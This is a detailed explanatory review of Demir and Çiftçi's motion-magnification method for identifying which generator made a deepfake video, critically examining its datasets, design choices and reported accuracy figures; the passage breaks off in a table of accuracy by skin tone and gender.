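# Ciftci and Demir's motion magnification method for identifying which generator made a deepfake

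## Identifying a deepfake's generator, and the authors' first method

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced a person's face or altered its expression or speech. Most deepfake detectors only classify a video as real or fake. In *How Do Deepfakes Move?*, Demir and Çiftçi (2024) describe a detector that also identifies the program that made a fake. They claim that amplifying the tiny movements of a face separates real videos from fakes, because the amplified movement comes from facial muscles in a real video but mostly from the program's errors in a fake. Since each program makes distinctive errors, the amplified video should also show which program made the fake.

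Ilke Demir of Intel Labs and Umur Aybars Çiftçi (also published as Ciftci) of Binghamton University wrote the paper. They posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on 28 December 2022, with Ciftci's name first. The revised version, with Demir's name first, appeared in 2024 at WACV, the IEEE/CVF Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision. In the revision, the headline accuracy on the main dataset rose from 97.17% to 97.77%. They also broadened a remark about what leading GANs (generative adversarial networks, neural networks that generate images) fail to reproduce, so that it covers "current generative models".

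Source detection means deciding whether a video is real and, if it is fake, which generator made it. A generator here is any program or model that produces fake video. Source detection is a classification problem with one class for each known generator and one for real videos, and every video gets exactly one label. Including the real class lets the detector take any video, so a platform can screen uploads without already knowing which are fake. Demir and Çiftçi grant that a researcher could ask only "which generator created this video?", but that question applies only to videos already known to be fake. They intend source detection to be used for tracking the malicious use of existing generators and noticing new ones.

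A class for real videos has another advantage. Bad lighting or a hand in front of the face can make a real video look wrong to a real-or-fake detector. An earlier paper, *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2020), argues that such a video still won't match any generator's signature, so it should land in the real class. But a fake from an unfamiliar generator doesn't match any signature either. Ciftci and colleagues ran their 2020 detector on 384 videos from four other collections, half of them real. It recognised between 93.6% and 100% of the real videos in each collection, but fakes from two collections with unfamiliar generators also tended towards the real class. The researchers took this as confirmation of their reasoning, but it also means that the detector can pass such fakes as real.

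Source detection is possible because each generator leaves a faint pattern of errors, called generative residue, in its output. Researchers first found such patterns in still images that neural networks had made from scratch. A deepfake gives researchers less to analyze, since only part of the frame is synthetic. To make the residue of four video generators visible, Ciftci and colleagues took one aligned face from each video, applied a denoising filter and kept the difference between the original and the filtered image. For each generator, they then added up these differences across all its videos and subtracted the noise of the real videos, which left a distinct pattern.

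Demir and Çiftçi divide deepfake detectors into two groups. "Blind" detectors are neural networks that train on real and fake videos and learn whatever artifacts separate them. Demir and Çiftçi object that these networks overfit to their training datasets and that an attacker can fool them with small deliberate changes. Detectors in the second group start from a signal that real people give off and that fakes should disturb, such as blinking, gaze, breathing or the pulse. Demir and Çiftçi place their own work in this group and expect it to generalize better to unfamiliar videos, as long as nobody trains a generator to reproduce the signal.

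That contrast is sharper for plain fake detection than for source detection. A pulse can mark a video as real, but no human signal identifies which generator made a fake. The classifier has to learn the generator's errors from labelled examples, much as a blind detector does. Ciftci and colleagues drew this distinction in 2020, noting that their earlier real-or-fake detector, FakeCatcher, relied on signatures in real videos, while their source detector relies on signatures in fakes. So the expected advantage on unfamiliar videos doesn't necessarily extend to naming generators. In source detection, the human signal provides a way of processing the video that, if the authors are right, makes the errors stand out more.

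### The two datasets

Training a source detector requires fakes whose generator is known, and few video datasets include them. The main dataset for this work is FaceForensics++, for which Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 YouTube videos of people facing the camera almost directly, with nothing covering the face, and made 1,000 fakes with each of four generators.

Two of the four generators put one person's face on another person. FaceSwap uses ordinary computer graphics. It fits a 3D template to landmarks on the source face, renders the result over the target face and corrects the colours. Deepfakes, which in this dataset is the name of a specific program, uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it. It trains one encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each. Decoding the target's encoded face with the source person's decoder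 rebuilds it with the source person's features.

Face2Face and NeuralTextures change a person's expression but keep their identity. Face2Face tracks the expressions in a source video and transfers them to a 3D model of the target's face. NeuralTextures learns a texture and a rendering network for the target person, and in this dataset it alters only the expression around the mouth. In a study with 204 participants, Rössler and colleagues found that viewers did worse than chance at telling whether NeuralTextures images were fake, except when the images were heavily compressed.

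FaceForensics++ gained a fifth generator, FaceShifter, after its first release. Li, Bao and colleagues (*FaceShifter*, 2019) built it from two networks. One merges the source person's identity with the target's pose, expression, lighting and background, and the other restores anything that partly covered the target's face, such as hair or glasses. With FaceShifter included, the dataset Demir and Çiftçi use has 1,000 real videos and 5,000 fakes.

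Their other dataset is much less even. Khalid, Tariq and colleagues (2021), in *FakeAVCeleb*, started from 500 short real videos of 500 celebrities and produced 19,500 fakes, some with cloned voices. They used three video generators:

- FaceSwap, which here means an encoder-decoder program and not the graphics-based FaceSwap of FaceForensics++. Its design is that of the program called Deepfakes in the other dataset.
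- FSGAN, which Nirkin, Keller and Hassner (2019), in *FSGAN*, designed to swap faces without any training on the two people involved. It adjusts for pose and expression, fills in hidden parts of the face and blends the result into the frame.
- Wav2Lip, the model from *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020), which changes the lip movements in a video to match a given piece of speech.

Demir and Çiftçi use about half of these fakes: 700 from FaceSwap, 3,963 from FSGAN and 5,014 from Wav2Lip. They also use the 500 real videos. Wav2Lip fakes make up about half of this material, and real videos about one in twenty. Khalid and colleagues also ran Wav2Lip over some videos that already had a swapped face, so there are two correct answers to which generator made each of those videos.

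### The heartbeat source detector

Ciftci and colleagues first tried the pulse as their human signal. When blood moves through the vessels of the face, its haemoglobin slightly changes how the skin reflects light. People can't see this change, but a program can recover the pulse from ordinary video by tracking the colour of a patch of skin, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG).

Their detector finds the face in each frame and keeps the area between the eyes and the mouth, which is mostly bare skin. It cuts this area into triangles and warps them into a flat rectangle, so that each spot on the cheek stays in the same place from frame to frame. After dividing the rectangle into 32 equal squares, it computes a PPG signal for each square over a window of 64 frames. It stacks these signals into a grid of 32 rows and 64 columns, then adds another 32 rows for their power spectra, which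 record how strongly each signal oscillates at each frequency. The authors call the 64-row grid a "PPG cell". It is in effect a small picture of how skin colour varied across the face during those frames.

A PPG cell has the form of an image, so an ordinary image classifier can process it. Ciftci and colleagues compared seven classifiers using 128-frame windows and chose VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network. VGG19 classified 81.06% of single cells correctly, while some more complex networks overfitted the training data and scored below 40% on the test set.

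A full video yields many cells, so the detector combines their results into one answer. For each class, it converts the probability *p* that VGG19 assigned in each cell to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and averages these over the cells. It then picks the class with the highest average. Log-odds give confident predictions more weight, since a probability of 0.6 becomes about 0.4 and a probability of 0.99 becomes about 4.6. With 128-frame windows, this did slightly better than simple majority voting, 84.93% against 84.47%.

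The authors report that the detector correctly labelled 93.39% of test videos, which were either real or made by one of the four generators then in FaceForensics++. They also retrained it with parts of the input missing. The table shows the percentage of videos in each class that were labelled correctly.

| Class | Full PPG cells | Without power spectra | Without biological signals |
|---|---|---|---|
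| Deepfakes | 94.7 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Face2Face | 91.7 | 94.7 | 87.3 |
| FaceSwap | 92.3 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| NeuralTextures | 81.9 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Real | 97.3 | 89.7 | 87.2 |
| Total as reported | 93.39 | 92.11 | 88.77 |

The authors take the fall from 93.39% to 88.77% as evidence that the pulse matters. Most of it comes from the real class, which drops by ten percentage points. The four generators drop by only about one point on average, and the detector identified FaceSwap and NeuralTextures slightly better without the biological signals. In this experiment, then, the pulse helped the detector recognise real people but did little to help it tell one generator from another.

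The total for the full cells is also odd. The test set has 300 videos in each class, so the total should equal the plain average of the five rows. It nearly does in the last column, but the average for the full cells is 91.6%, and Ciftci and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 91.6% is the right figure, removing the biological signals lowered accuracy by about three points, not nearly five. However, another of their comparisons suggests a larger contribution from the signals, because VGG19 trained on plain face images reached only 76.67%. The run "without biological signals" must have differed from that one in some other way that the paper doesn't explain, so the true contribution of PPG is hard to determine. The paper's 97.29% accuracy for detecting fake videos is also identical to the share of real videos that the detector labelled as real.

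The method extended fairly easily to a new generator. When the authors added 1,000 fakes from another dataset, CelebDF, as a sixth class and retrained, overall accuracy was 93.69%, and they needed no matching real videos. In 2023 the same three authors published an extended version in the journal *The Visual Computer*. It keeps the main result of 93.39% and adds tests on six datasets, across skin tones and genders, and under compression and other processing.

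### A pulse in newer deepfakes

The 2020 paper is based on the premise that no generator could yet produce a deepfake with a consistent pulse. In April 2025, researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich-Hertz-Institut (HHI) in Berlin published evidence that this is no longer true. The institute's summary, *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025), describes fakes that carry over the heartbeat of the person in the original footage.

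The team filmed twelve people in a studio under even lighting and recorded an electrocardiogram or a contact pulse measurement for some of them. From this footage they made 858 deepfakes with autoencoders, training one for each pair of people, and 32 with DeepFaceLive, an open-source tool for swapping faces in real time. Each fake takes its head movements and expressions from a real recording, called the driving video. The team aligned the face in every frame, extracted one pulse signal for the whole face and subtracted the noise they found in the background.

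In genuine videos, the heart rate they extracted differed from the true one by an average of 1.80 beats per minute. For the fakes, the average difference from the heart rate of the person in the driving video was 1.85 for the autoencoder and 3.24 for DeepFaceLive. Changes in heart rate over the course of a fake also followed those in its driving video, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the autoencoder fakes and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive. So the fakes have a plausible pulse, and it belongs to the person whose face the software covered up. The institute's statement that the heart rate patterns "matched exactly" is an overstatement, given the median correlation of 0.55 for the autoencoder fakes. The copied pulse was also weaker relative to noise than a real one (−3.35 decibels against −1.97).

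This finding doesn't overturn the heartbeat source detector's 2020 results on their own data. For fakes from FaceForensics++, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.91 and the signal was very noisy. The Fraunhofer team also measured a single pulse for the entire face, whereas a PPG cell holds 32 local signals. They think local patterns of blood flow can still reveal a fake, and a first classifier that used maps of these patterns achieved an area under the ROC curve of 87.4%, where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Fraunhofer HHI therefore calls for detectors that analyse local blood flow. But the finding does mean that researchers can no longer assume a fake face lacks a believable pulse. Judging by the table above, the 2020 detector relied on the pulse most when recognising real videos.

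The study also offers some evidence about what the 2020 detector was measuring. The Fraunhofer researchers measured heart rate most accurately with ten-second windows, and the spread of their errors roughly tripled with five-second windows. Ciftci and colleagues got their best results from 64 frames, a little over two seconds at 30 frames per second, and accuracy fell to 73.75% at 512 frames. They attribute this to extra noise in long windows, which may be right, but a detector that relied mainly on the heartbeat should do better with more than two or three beats. It seems more likely that the detector relied mostly on generative residue.

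The motion paper came out first, so none of this can explain why Demir and Çiftçi left the pulse for motion. By their own account, while working on FakeCatcher they had discussed a second way to detect the heartbeat, ballistocardiography, which measures the minute body movements each beat causes. It would have required people to keep their faces still, because any ordinary movement swamps the motion of the veins. This led them to ask how consistent small facial movements are in deepfakes generally, whether or not the heart causes them. They settled on what they call sub-muscular motion, and on revealing it with motion magnification, which enlarges movements in a video that are too small to see. They proposed that this motion characterises real faces better than the pulse does, and that generators damage it more easily.

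## Building the motion detector step by step

When a person speaks or frowns, the facial muscles move neighbouring patches of skin together. Demir and Çiftçi expect magnification to exaggerate this movement while keeping it coordinated. They argue that in a fake, the generator's errors from frame to frame are larger than any fine muscle movement, so magnification mostly brings out the errors that identify the generator.

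If a generator's errors are distinctive enough, a classifier could identify the generator even if muscle movement contributed nothing. High accuracy alone therefore supports the hypothesis's claim about errors more than its claim about muscles.

Demir and Çiftçi first present visual evidence. They magnified real videos and matching fakes from all five FaceForensics++ generators and compared consecutive frames. After deep magnification, movement appears as blur, which they describe as local and structured in real faces. In the fakes, they reported "uniform blur" in the 2022 version and "significant deformations" in the 2024 revision. The revision also looks more closely at one real face and five fakes of it. The real face shows movement on the cheek, the Deepfakes version moves asymmetrically, and the NeuralTextures and FaceSwap versions have exaggerated boundaries.

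These images make the hypothesis plausible for a handful of faces. The paper gives no averages over the dataset, so the images can't show how common the patterns are, and it doesn't measure whether the cheek movement comes from muscle. An exaggerated boundary could come from slight jitter at the edge of the altered region. That jitter would still help identify a generator, but it would be little evidence of how real faces move.

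### Phase-based magnification

Wadhwa, Rubinstein and colleagues introduced the older of the two magnification methods in *Phase-Based Video Motion Processing* (2013). It is easiest to follow for a pattern of stripes whose brightness at position *x* is *A* cos(*ωx*), where *A* is the contrast and *ω* is higher the closer together the stripes are. If the stripes shift by a small distance *δ*, the brightness becomes

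*A* cos(*ω*(*x* + *δ*)) = *A* cos(*ωx* + *ωδ*).

The shift has changed the phase, the position within the wave's cycle, by *ωδ*. The method follows the phase at each point over time and applies a temporal filter, which keeps changes at chosen frequencies and removes the constant part *ωx*. It then multiplies the remaining *ωδ* by a factor *α* and adds the result to the original phase:

*A* cos(*ωx* + *ωδ* + *αωδ*) = *A* cos(*ω*(*x* + (1 + *α*)*δ*)).

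These are the same stripes, shifted 1 + *α* times as far. If the stripes are 20 pixels apart, a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes the phase by 1.8 degrees. With *α* = 9, the change becomes 18 degrees and the stripes move by a whole pixel.

Any image is a sum of such waves, but different parts of a face move differently, so one phase per wave isn't enough. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore use a bank of filters called a complex steerable pyramid, which splits each frame into waves of various sizes and directions, with a separate phase for each location. After changing the phases, they add the pieces back together. Each filter covers only a small area, which limits how far the method can move anything. With a standard pyramid, the added shift *αδ* must stay below a quarter of the wavelength, or the image blurs and breaks up. Large movements in the original video also cause artifacts.

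An earlier "linear" method multiplied changes in brightness, and so it multiplied the noise as well. Phase-based magnification shifts the noise around without making it stronger. It therefore magnifies a generator's errors only if they vary between frames in a way that disturbs the phase, and it magnifies that disturbance as if it were movement. Wadhwa and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses, since noisy phases can make it magnify incorrect motions, but those motions are the signal Demir and Çiftçi are looking for.

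### Deep magnification

Oh, Jaroensri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Video Motion Magnification*, replaced the hand-designed filters with a neural network that learns its own. The network takes two frames, *a* and *b*, and has three parts:

- The encoder converts each frame into a shape representation, *M*, and a separate texture representation that holds information about intensity.
- The manipulator exaggerates the change in shape by computing *M*<sub>a</sub> + *α*(*M*<sub>b</sub> − *M*<sub>a</sub>). With *α* = 1 this gives back the shape of frame *b*, and with *α* = 2 it doubles the change. In practice the network also has some nonlinear layers around the multiplication, which reduce blur and noise.
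- The decoder combines the new shape with the texture and produces the magnified frame.

To separate shape from texture, the researchers altered the colours of some training frames and penalised the network if its shape representation changed. Real pairs of videos showing the same movement at two sizes are hard to obtain, so they built 100,000 synthetic examples, most with photographed objects pasted onto background images. The objects and backgrounds moved by up to 10 pixels, and some examples contained no movement so the network would learn what noise looks like.

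On synthetic tests, the network outperformed the phase-based method for movements as small as a hundredth of a pixel. It also produced fewer false ripples next to edges. *Revisiting Learning-based Video Motion Magnification for Real-time Processing* (2024) describes the network as the de facto standard and reports that hand-designed methods distort and weaken the motion they are meant to magnify.

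### Why the detector uses both

Given these results, Demir and Çiftçi need a reason to use the phase-based method, and they cite a limitation that Oh and colleagues report in their own network. In a close-up of an eye, the iris moved so little that only a temporal filter could pick out the movement. The network, trained without such filters, produced an almost still output, while the phase-based method revealed the movement. Demir and Çiftçi conclude that a detector looking for sub-muscular motion needs phase-based magnification too.

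The eye example is weaker support than it seems. It came from a camera recording 500 frames per second, with the filter set to 30–50 Hz. A video recorded at 30 frames per second can't represent movement faster than 15 Hz. So the example shows that phase-based magnification helps when the camera is fast enough and someone knows which frequencies to select, but neither condition obviously holds for faces in online videos.

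Other researchers had already tried magnification for simply detecting fakes, with mixed results. *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (Das, Negi and Smeaton, 2021) used the linear method, and Demir and Çiftçi describe the outcome as negative. *Exposing AI-Generated Videos with Motion Magnification* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2021) used a convolutional network followed by an LSTM, a network for processing sequences.

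Demir and Çiftçi report that *Motion Magnified 3-D Residual-in-Dense Network for Deepfake Detection* (Mehra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) achieved 93% accuracy on FaceForensics++. But they contradict themselves about its method, listing it in one passage as having no explicit motion magnification and saying in another that it uses only phase-based magnification. The title suggests the second description is right. None of these earlier detectors identifies the generator.

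### From video to magnified frames

The motion detector first takes four evenly spaced samples from each video. Each sample has 16 consecutive frames, about half a second at 30 frames per second. Taking the same number of samples from every video prevents longer videos from dominating the training. A program called OpenFace then finds and aligns the face in each frame, and the detector fits it to an image of 112 × 112 pixels. Alignment removes some of the ordinary head movement that magnification would otherwise exaggerate. Ciftci and Demir also keep the samples short because large movements can overpower the generator's errors.

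Both magnification methods then process each sample. Deep magnification, set to 2x, returns 16 frames with three channels each. Phase-based magnification uses a sliding window of five frames and returns one single-channel frame per window. The window moves one frame at a time, from frames 1–5 to frames 12–16, giving 12 outputs. In general, *ω* frames and a window of *t* frames give *ω* − (*t* − 1) outputs. The detector combines the phase-based frames with the corresponding deep-magnified frames, so each sample becomes a block of numbers measuring 112 × 112 × 12 × 4.

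To choose the settings, Demir and Çiftçi tested each method alone. With deep magnification, accuracy fell from 91.54% at 2x to 86.86% at 3x, 83.16% at 4x and 74.90% at 10x. This fits their suspicion that Das and colleagues had destroyed the generator's traces by magnifying too much. The paper reports no run at 1x, which would mean no magnification, so its experiments don't show whether a little magnification works better than none.

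The results for phase-based magnification are harder to interpret because a longer window also leaves the classifier with fewer frames. The formula above gives the middle column.

| Phase window (frames) | Frames left from a 16-frame sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 79.88% |
| 5 | 12 | 85.61% |
| 7 | 10 | 81.26% |
| 10 | 7 | 82.92% |
| 16 | 1 | 64.85% |

The poor result for the 16-frame window may have little to do with magnification, since the classifier received a single image. Even so, the classifier's accuracy was far above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six classes.

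Using both methods together raised accuracy to 95.92%, from 91.54% with deep magnification alone, which cut the error rate roughly in half. Demir and Çiftçi take the improvement as support for their dual representation. The gain shows that the phase channel adds useful information, but an ordinary greyscale copy of the face might also have added some. A run with deep magnification plus unmagnified frames would have settled this.

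### The frequencies the phase filter selects

The phase channel's filter settings give reason to doubt that it isolates fine facial movement, because they appear to belong to a high-speed recording of a guitar string. Demir and Çiftçi say they took the settings unchanged from Wadhwa and colleagues, and list them as 600, 72 and 92 frames per second. Wadhwa and colleagues discuss a guitar video without printing these numbers, but Oh and colleagues list them for a guitar video, as a band of 72–92 Hz in footage with 600 frames per second. That band suits the lowest string of a guitar, which vibrates at about 82 Hz.

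A digital filter operates on frames, so the frequencies it selects in hertz depend on the frame rate. At 600 frames per second, 72 to 92 Hz is 0.12 to about 0.153 cycles per frame. At 30 frames per second, the same filter selects 3.6 to 4.6 Hz. Demir and Çiftçi offer no reason to expect sub-muscular motion in that band.

The five-frame window is also too short for the 3.6 to 4.6 Hz band, because one cycle at these frequencies lasts between 6.5 and 8.3 frames. A Fourier transform of five frames at this frame rate can only separate components at 0, 6 and 12 Hz. If the filter kept only the components between 3.6 and 4.6 Hz, it would find none, and the method would return the frame without magnification. The paper doesn't specify the type of filter, and other types would pass a broad mixture of frequencies. Ciftci and Demir also observed that ten-frame windows produce something close to an average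 image, which suggests that their filter did alter the frames, but it can hardly have selected a narrow band. For comparison, Oh and colleagues illustrate a filter for slow movement that spans almost 450 frames.

The measured accuracy is valid whatever the filter selects, but the explanation for it is less certain, because the phase channel was supposed to supply the fine muscle movement that deep magnification might miss.

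### Classifying the samples

The classifier resembles C3D, a convolutional network whose filters extend over time as well as height and width, so it can learn patterns of change between frames. It has five convolutional blocks with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels and three frames. Two layers of 4,096 units follow, and half the units are switched off at random during training to limit overfitting. Demir and Çiftçi compared this design with five others on single samples.

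| Network | Test accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C3D-style network | 95.92% | 99.66% |
| SqueezeNet | 62.65% | 99.19% |
| Simple3DViT | 53.56% | 93.11% |
| ShuffleNet | 48.16% | 98.85% |
| 3DViT | 45.97% | 98.60% |
| CNN-LSTM | 44.21% | 95.76% |

Ciftci and Demir argue that deeper and more complex networks overfit because magnified input already makes the generator's traces prominent. That may be true of the two vision transformers, Simple3DViT and 3DViT, but it doesn't fit ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet, which are compact designs. SqueezeNet is known for matching an older network, AlexNet, with one fiftieth of the parameters. The C3D-style network isn't especially small, and it fitted the training data more closely than any of the others. It clearly suits this input, but the comparison doesn't show why, and its lead of 33 percentage points over the runner-up is large enough that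 differences in training may have contributed.

A simple network also saves computing time, though magnification uses up some of the time saved. Demir and Çiftçi say magnification takes the most computation of any part of the system and describe it as an offline task done once per dataset. In practical use, however, every new video would need to be magnified.

Sample length moderately affected accuracy. With 4 frames per sample, the detector classified 91.18% of samples and 94.95% of videos correctly. With 8 frames the figures were 91.12% and 95.61%, and with 16 they were 95.95% and 97.77%. (The paper gives the 16-frame sample accuracy as 95.92% elsewhere.) Ciftci and Demir say that even longer samples reduce video accuracy because they include large movements, but they give no figures for this.

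The four-frame result is puzzling because four frames can't fill a five-frame window. That run must have used a shorter window or no phase channel, and the paper doesn't specify which. Either way, about an eighth of a second of video was enough to classify nine samples in ten correctly. Facial muscles move little in so short a time, so the result fits better with the network detecting generators' errors than with it detecting coordinated muscle movement.

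### Combining the samples

The detector labels a whole video by averaging the class probabilities from its four samples and picking the class with the highest average. Demir and Çiftçi report 97.77% video accuracy with averaging, 97.17% with majority voting and 90.61% with log-odds, the method used by the heartbeat source detector. Combining four samples with log-odds was less accurate than classifying single samples, which the network got right 95.92% of the time.

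Overconfidence is a likely cause. Suppose three samples give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and one wrong class 0.05, while the fourth gives that wrong class 0.99999. Averaging the probabilities favours the correct class, by about 0.68 to 0.29, but log-odds favour the wrong one because the fourth sample's near-certainty outweighs the other three samples. Ciftci and Demir suggest that log-odds may work better for longer videos, where a single sample would carry less weight.

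The number of samples mattered less than it appears from the published figures. In 2024, Demir and Çiftçi reported accuracies of 95.72% for one sample, 94.83% for two, 96.88% for three and 97.77% for four. In December 2022, when they still used majority voting, they reported the same first three figures and 97.17% for four. The figures for two and three samples therefore probably come from voting, which would also help explain the dip at two, since two votes that disagree tie. With voting throughout, the fourth sample adds only 0.29 percentage points, or about five of the 1,800 test videos. The change to averaging accounts for about eleven more.

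The paper describes a split into training and test videos but no validation set. Ciftci and Demir therefore appear to have chosen these settings based on accuracy on the same test videos that produced the final result, which would make that result somewhat optimistic.

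## Reading the reported accuracy

For the main test, Demir and Çiftçi divided FaceForensics++ 70/30. They trained the motion detector on 700 real videos and 700 fakes from each of the five generators, then tested it on the remaining 1,800 videos, 300 from each group. It labelled 97.77% of them correctly, making about 40 errors. The 2022 version, which used majority voting, had an accuracy of 97.17%, or 51 errors. On FakeAVCeleb, which they say they split in the same proportions, accuracy was 94.03%.

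The FaceForensics++ result is probably a little too high, because there appears to have been no validation set. This problem is less likely to affect the FakeAVCeleb result, since the published comparisons of settings appear to use FaceForensics++. However, the 94.03% figure is the same in both versions even though the method of combining samples changed, so Demir and Çiftçi may not have recalculated it.

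Their choice of split could also affect the accuracy. Each fake in FaceForensics++ involves two source videos, and the dataset's official split keeps these pairs together so that no test fake shares footage with the training set. Demir and Çiftçi made their own split and don't explain how they assigned the fakes. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, measured the effect of overlap between training and test data on Celeb-DF++, a collection of celebrity deepfakes made with 22 methods. Training on fakes of the same pairs of people as the test fakes inflated the results, while training on the real videos behind the test fakes slightly lowered them. It is therefore hard to guess whether an overlap would have raised or lowered the 97.77%.

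### Errors by class

The 2022 version includes a confusion matrix for each dataset, showing which labels the videos in each class received. The table below condenses both matrices, giving results as percentages of the videos in each class.

| Dataset | True class | Correct | Labelled real | Labelled as a wrong generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Deepfakes | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
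| | Face2Face | 99.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| | FaceShifter | 99.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| | FaceSwap | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | NeuralTextures | 93.00 | 5.67 | 1.33 |
| | Real | 91.00 | – | 9.00 |
| FakeAVCeleb | FaceSwap | 97.53 | 0.00 | 2.46 |
| | FSGAN | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Wav2Lip | 84.85 | 5.05 | 10.10 |
| | Real | 91.43 | – | 8.57 |

The accuracies for the six FaceForensics++ classes average to exactly 97.17%, as they should with 300 videos in each class. NeuralTextures and real videos account for 48 of the 51 errors. In both datasets, the detector was least accurate at identifying the generator that changes only the mouth area, which is NeuralTextures in FaceForensics++ and Wav2Lip in the other. This may be because a smaller altered area gives the classifier less residue.

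The FakeAVCeleb percentages don't fit the stated split. Thirty percent of the 500 real videos is 150, and no whole number of correct labels out of 150 gives 91.43%, but 64 out of 70 does. Similarly, 97.53% fits 79 of 81 FaceSwap fakes, and 84.85% fits 84 of 99 Wav2Lip fakes. If the rest of the test set was 135 FSGAN fakes, all labelled correctly, the overall result is 362 out of 385, or 94.03%. These counts are an inference, and multiples of them would fit too, but the test set was probably a few hundred videos rather than the roughly 3,050 the split implies. With the stated split, the class figures would give an overall accuracy of about 92%.

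### "Real" as the default class

Demir and Çiftçi explain that the detector does better on fakes because the network learns the amplified residue each generator leaves. Real videos have no such residue, so "real" becomes what they call the "chaotic" class, where unknown or less confident cases end up. The errors on FaceForensics++ partly fit this account, since the detector labelled 20 of the 24 misclassified fakes as real. The errors on FakeAVCeleb don't favour "real" in this way, as the mislabelled Wav2Lip fakes divide evenly among FaceSwap, FSGAN and real, which is what would happen if the detector were guessing.

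The account also doesn't explain the errors on real videos. If the detector puts doubtful cases in the real class, it should rarely misclassify a real video. But it assigned 27 of the 300 real videos to a generator, 18 of them to Face2Face or NeuralTextures.

In 2020, Ciftci and colleagues described the real class as "chaotic", and their detector was most accurate on real videos, at 97.3%. The motion detector, however, is least accurate on real videos in FaceForensics++. This may be because magnification also enlarges their compression noise and small alignment errors, which can then look like a generator's residue, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

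### False alarms when fakes are rare

Only one test video in six is real, so errors on real videos barely lower the overall accuracy. On a platform that screens uploads, nearly every video is real. Suppose 10,000 uploads include 100 fakes, all from the five known generators. At the 2022 error rates, the detector would flag about 99 of the fakes and 9% of the 9,900 real videos, or 891 false alarms. Only one flagged video in ten would be fake, and overall accuracy would fall to about 91%. The 9% is uncertain because it comes from only 300 videos. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 13%, or roughly 620 to 1,270 false alarms.

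Counts of each generator's fakes would be even less reliable. The detector labelled 3.33% of real test videos as Face2Face. At that rate, it would mislabel about 330 of the 9,900 real videos this way. If the 100 fakes came equally from the five generators, only 20 would be Face2Face. Anyone who counted these labels to track generator misuse would overestimate Face2Face use about seventeenfold.

The 2022 version of the paper describes the 91% as "fake detection accuracy", while the 2024 version describes it as real-class accuracy and warns against confusing the two. For comparison, Demir and Çiftçi give a fake detection accuracy of 95.12% on FakeAVCeleb, which they say comes from a different classification that they don't describe. About 95.1% of their FakeAVCeleb videos are fake, so if the test set had the same mix, a program that labelled every video as fake would have had about the same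 accuracy.

### The lead over the heartbeat source detector

In the 2024 version, Ciftci and Demir claim 97.77% accuracy, 4.08 percentage points above the 93.69% of the best earlier source detector. The two figures come from different sets of classes. Ciftci and colleagues got the 93.69% in a 2020 test that added CelebDF as a sixth class, whereas the motion detector's sixth class is FaceShifter.

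CelebDF is also unusual because its videos come from a different collection than all the others. A classifier could identify them by recognising the collection, without learning anything about the generator. Harraq found that a small network could perfectly separate the real videos of Celeb-DF from those of FaceForensics++ using only a colour signal like the one in the heartbeat detector's PPG cells. Harraq didn't test the heartbeat detector itself. The detector can't have relied completely on this shortcut, because it identified only 92.17% of the CelebDF fakes.

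The rest of the comparison has a similar problem. Demir and Çiftçi list six ordinary image networks, from ResNet50 at 63.25% to Xception at 83.50%, and all six figures match the 2020 table to the second decimal. They appear to have copied the results without retraining the networks on a dataset that includes FaceShifter. The 2020 table probably had only five classes for these networks, since its 46.53% for VGG19 on full frames also appears in that paper's five-class ablation.

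A fairer comparison uses only the classes both detectors had. The table gives the percentage of videos labelled correctly, and the motion detector's figures are from 2022.

| Class | Motion detector | Heartbeat source detector, six classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 100.00 | 94.66 |
| Face2Face | 99.33 | 91.66 |
| FaceSwap | 100.00 | 92.66 |
| NeuralTextures | 93.00 | 86.62 |
| Real | 91.00 | 96.89 |
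| FaceShifter | 99.67 | – |
| CelebDF | – | 92.17 |
| Average of the six classes | 97.17 | 92.44 |
| Total as reported | 97.17 | 93.69 |

On the five shared classes, the motion detector averages 96.7% and the heartbeat detector 92.5%, so the motion detector still leads by about four points. That lead comes entirely from identifying generators, where it is ahead by nearly seven points across the four shared ones. On real videos, it is behind by almost six. In the example of 10,000 uploads, the heartbeat detector would raise about 300 false alarms, a third as many as the motion detector.

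Demir and Çiftçi replaced the pulse with motion on the idea that generators damage motion more easily and that motion characterises real faces better. The results are compatible with the first idea but not the second, since the detector that uses the pulse recognises more of the real videos. The motion detector also does worse on real videos than on any other class, which would be surprising if fine muscle movement were an equally good sign of a real face.

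The 2020 totals also call for some caution, because the heartbeat detector's six classes average 92.44% but its reported total is 93.69%. Its five-class result has the same kind of discrepancy. A different averaging formula is unlikely to be the cause, because the totals for 128-frame and 256-frame windows match their class averages. Unequal class sizes could explain the six-class figure but not the five-class one. If the class figures are right, the motion detector's overall lead was larger than Demir and Çiftçi claimed.

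Ciftci and Demir compare their 97.77% accuracy at identifying the generator with the 93% of Mehra and colleagues' detector, which has a different task, separating real videos from fakes. Merging all the generators in the 2022 confusion matrix into a single "fake" class gives their method 97.4% accuracy on that task, on a test set where labelling every video as fake would score 83.3%.

### Accuracy by skin tone and gender

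FakeAVCeleb labels its celebrities by gender and by five groups that Demir and Çiftçi call skin tones, although the names refer to regions. Their paper reports accuracy for single samples and for whole videos.

| Group | Men, samples | Men, videos | Women, samples | Women, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 79.58% | 89.19% | 96.56% | 93.59% |
| American | 95.63% | 97.44% | 89.79% | 94.74% |
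| Asian | 85.76% | 89.74% | 84.25% | 84.21% |
| European | 86.46% | 92.11% | 93.12% | 94.87% |
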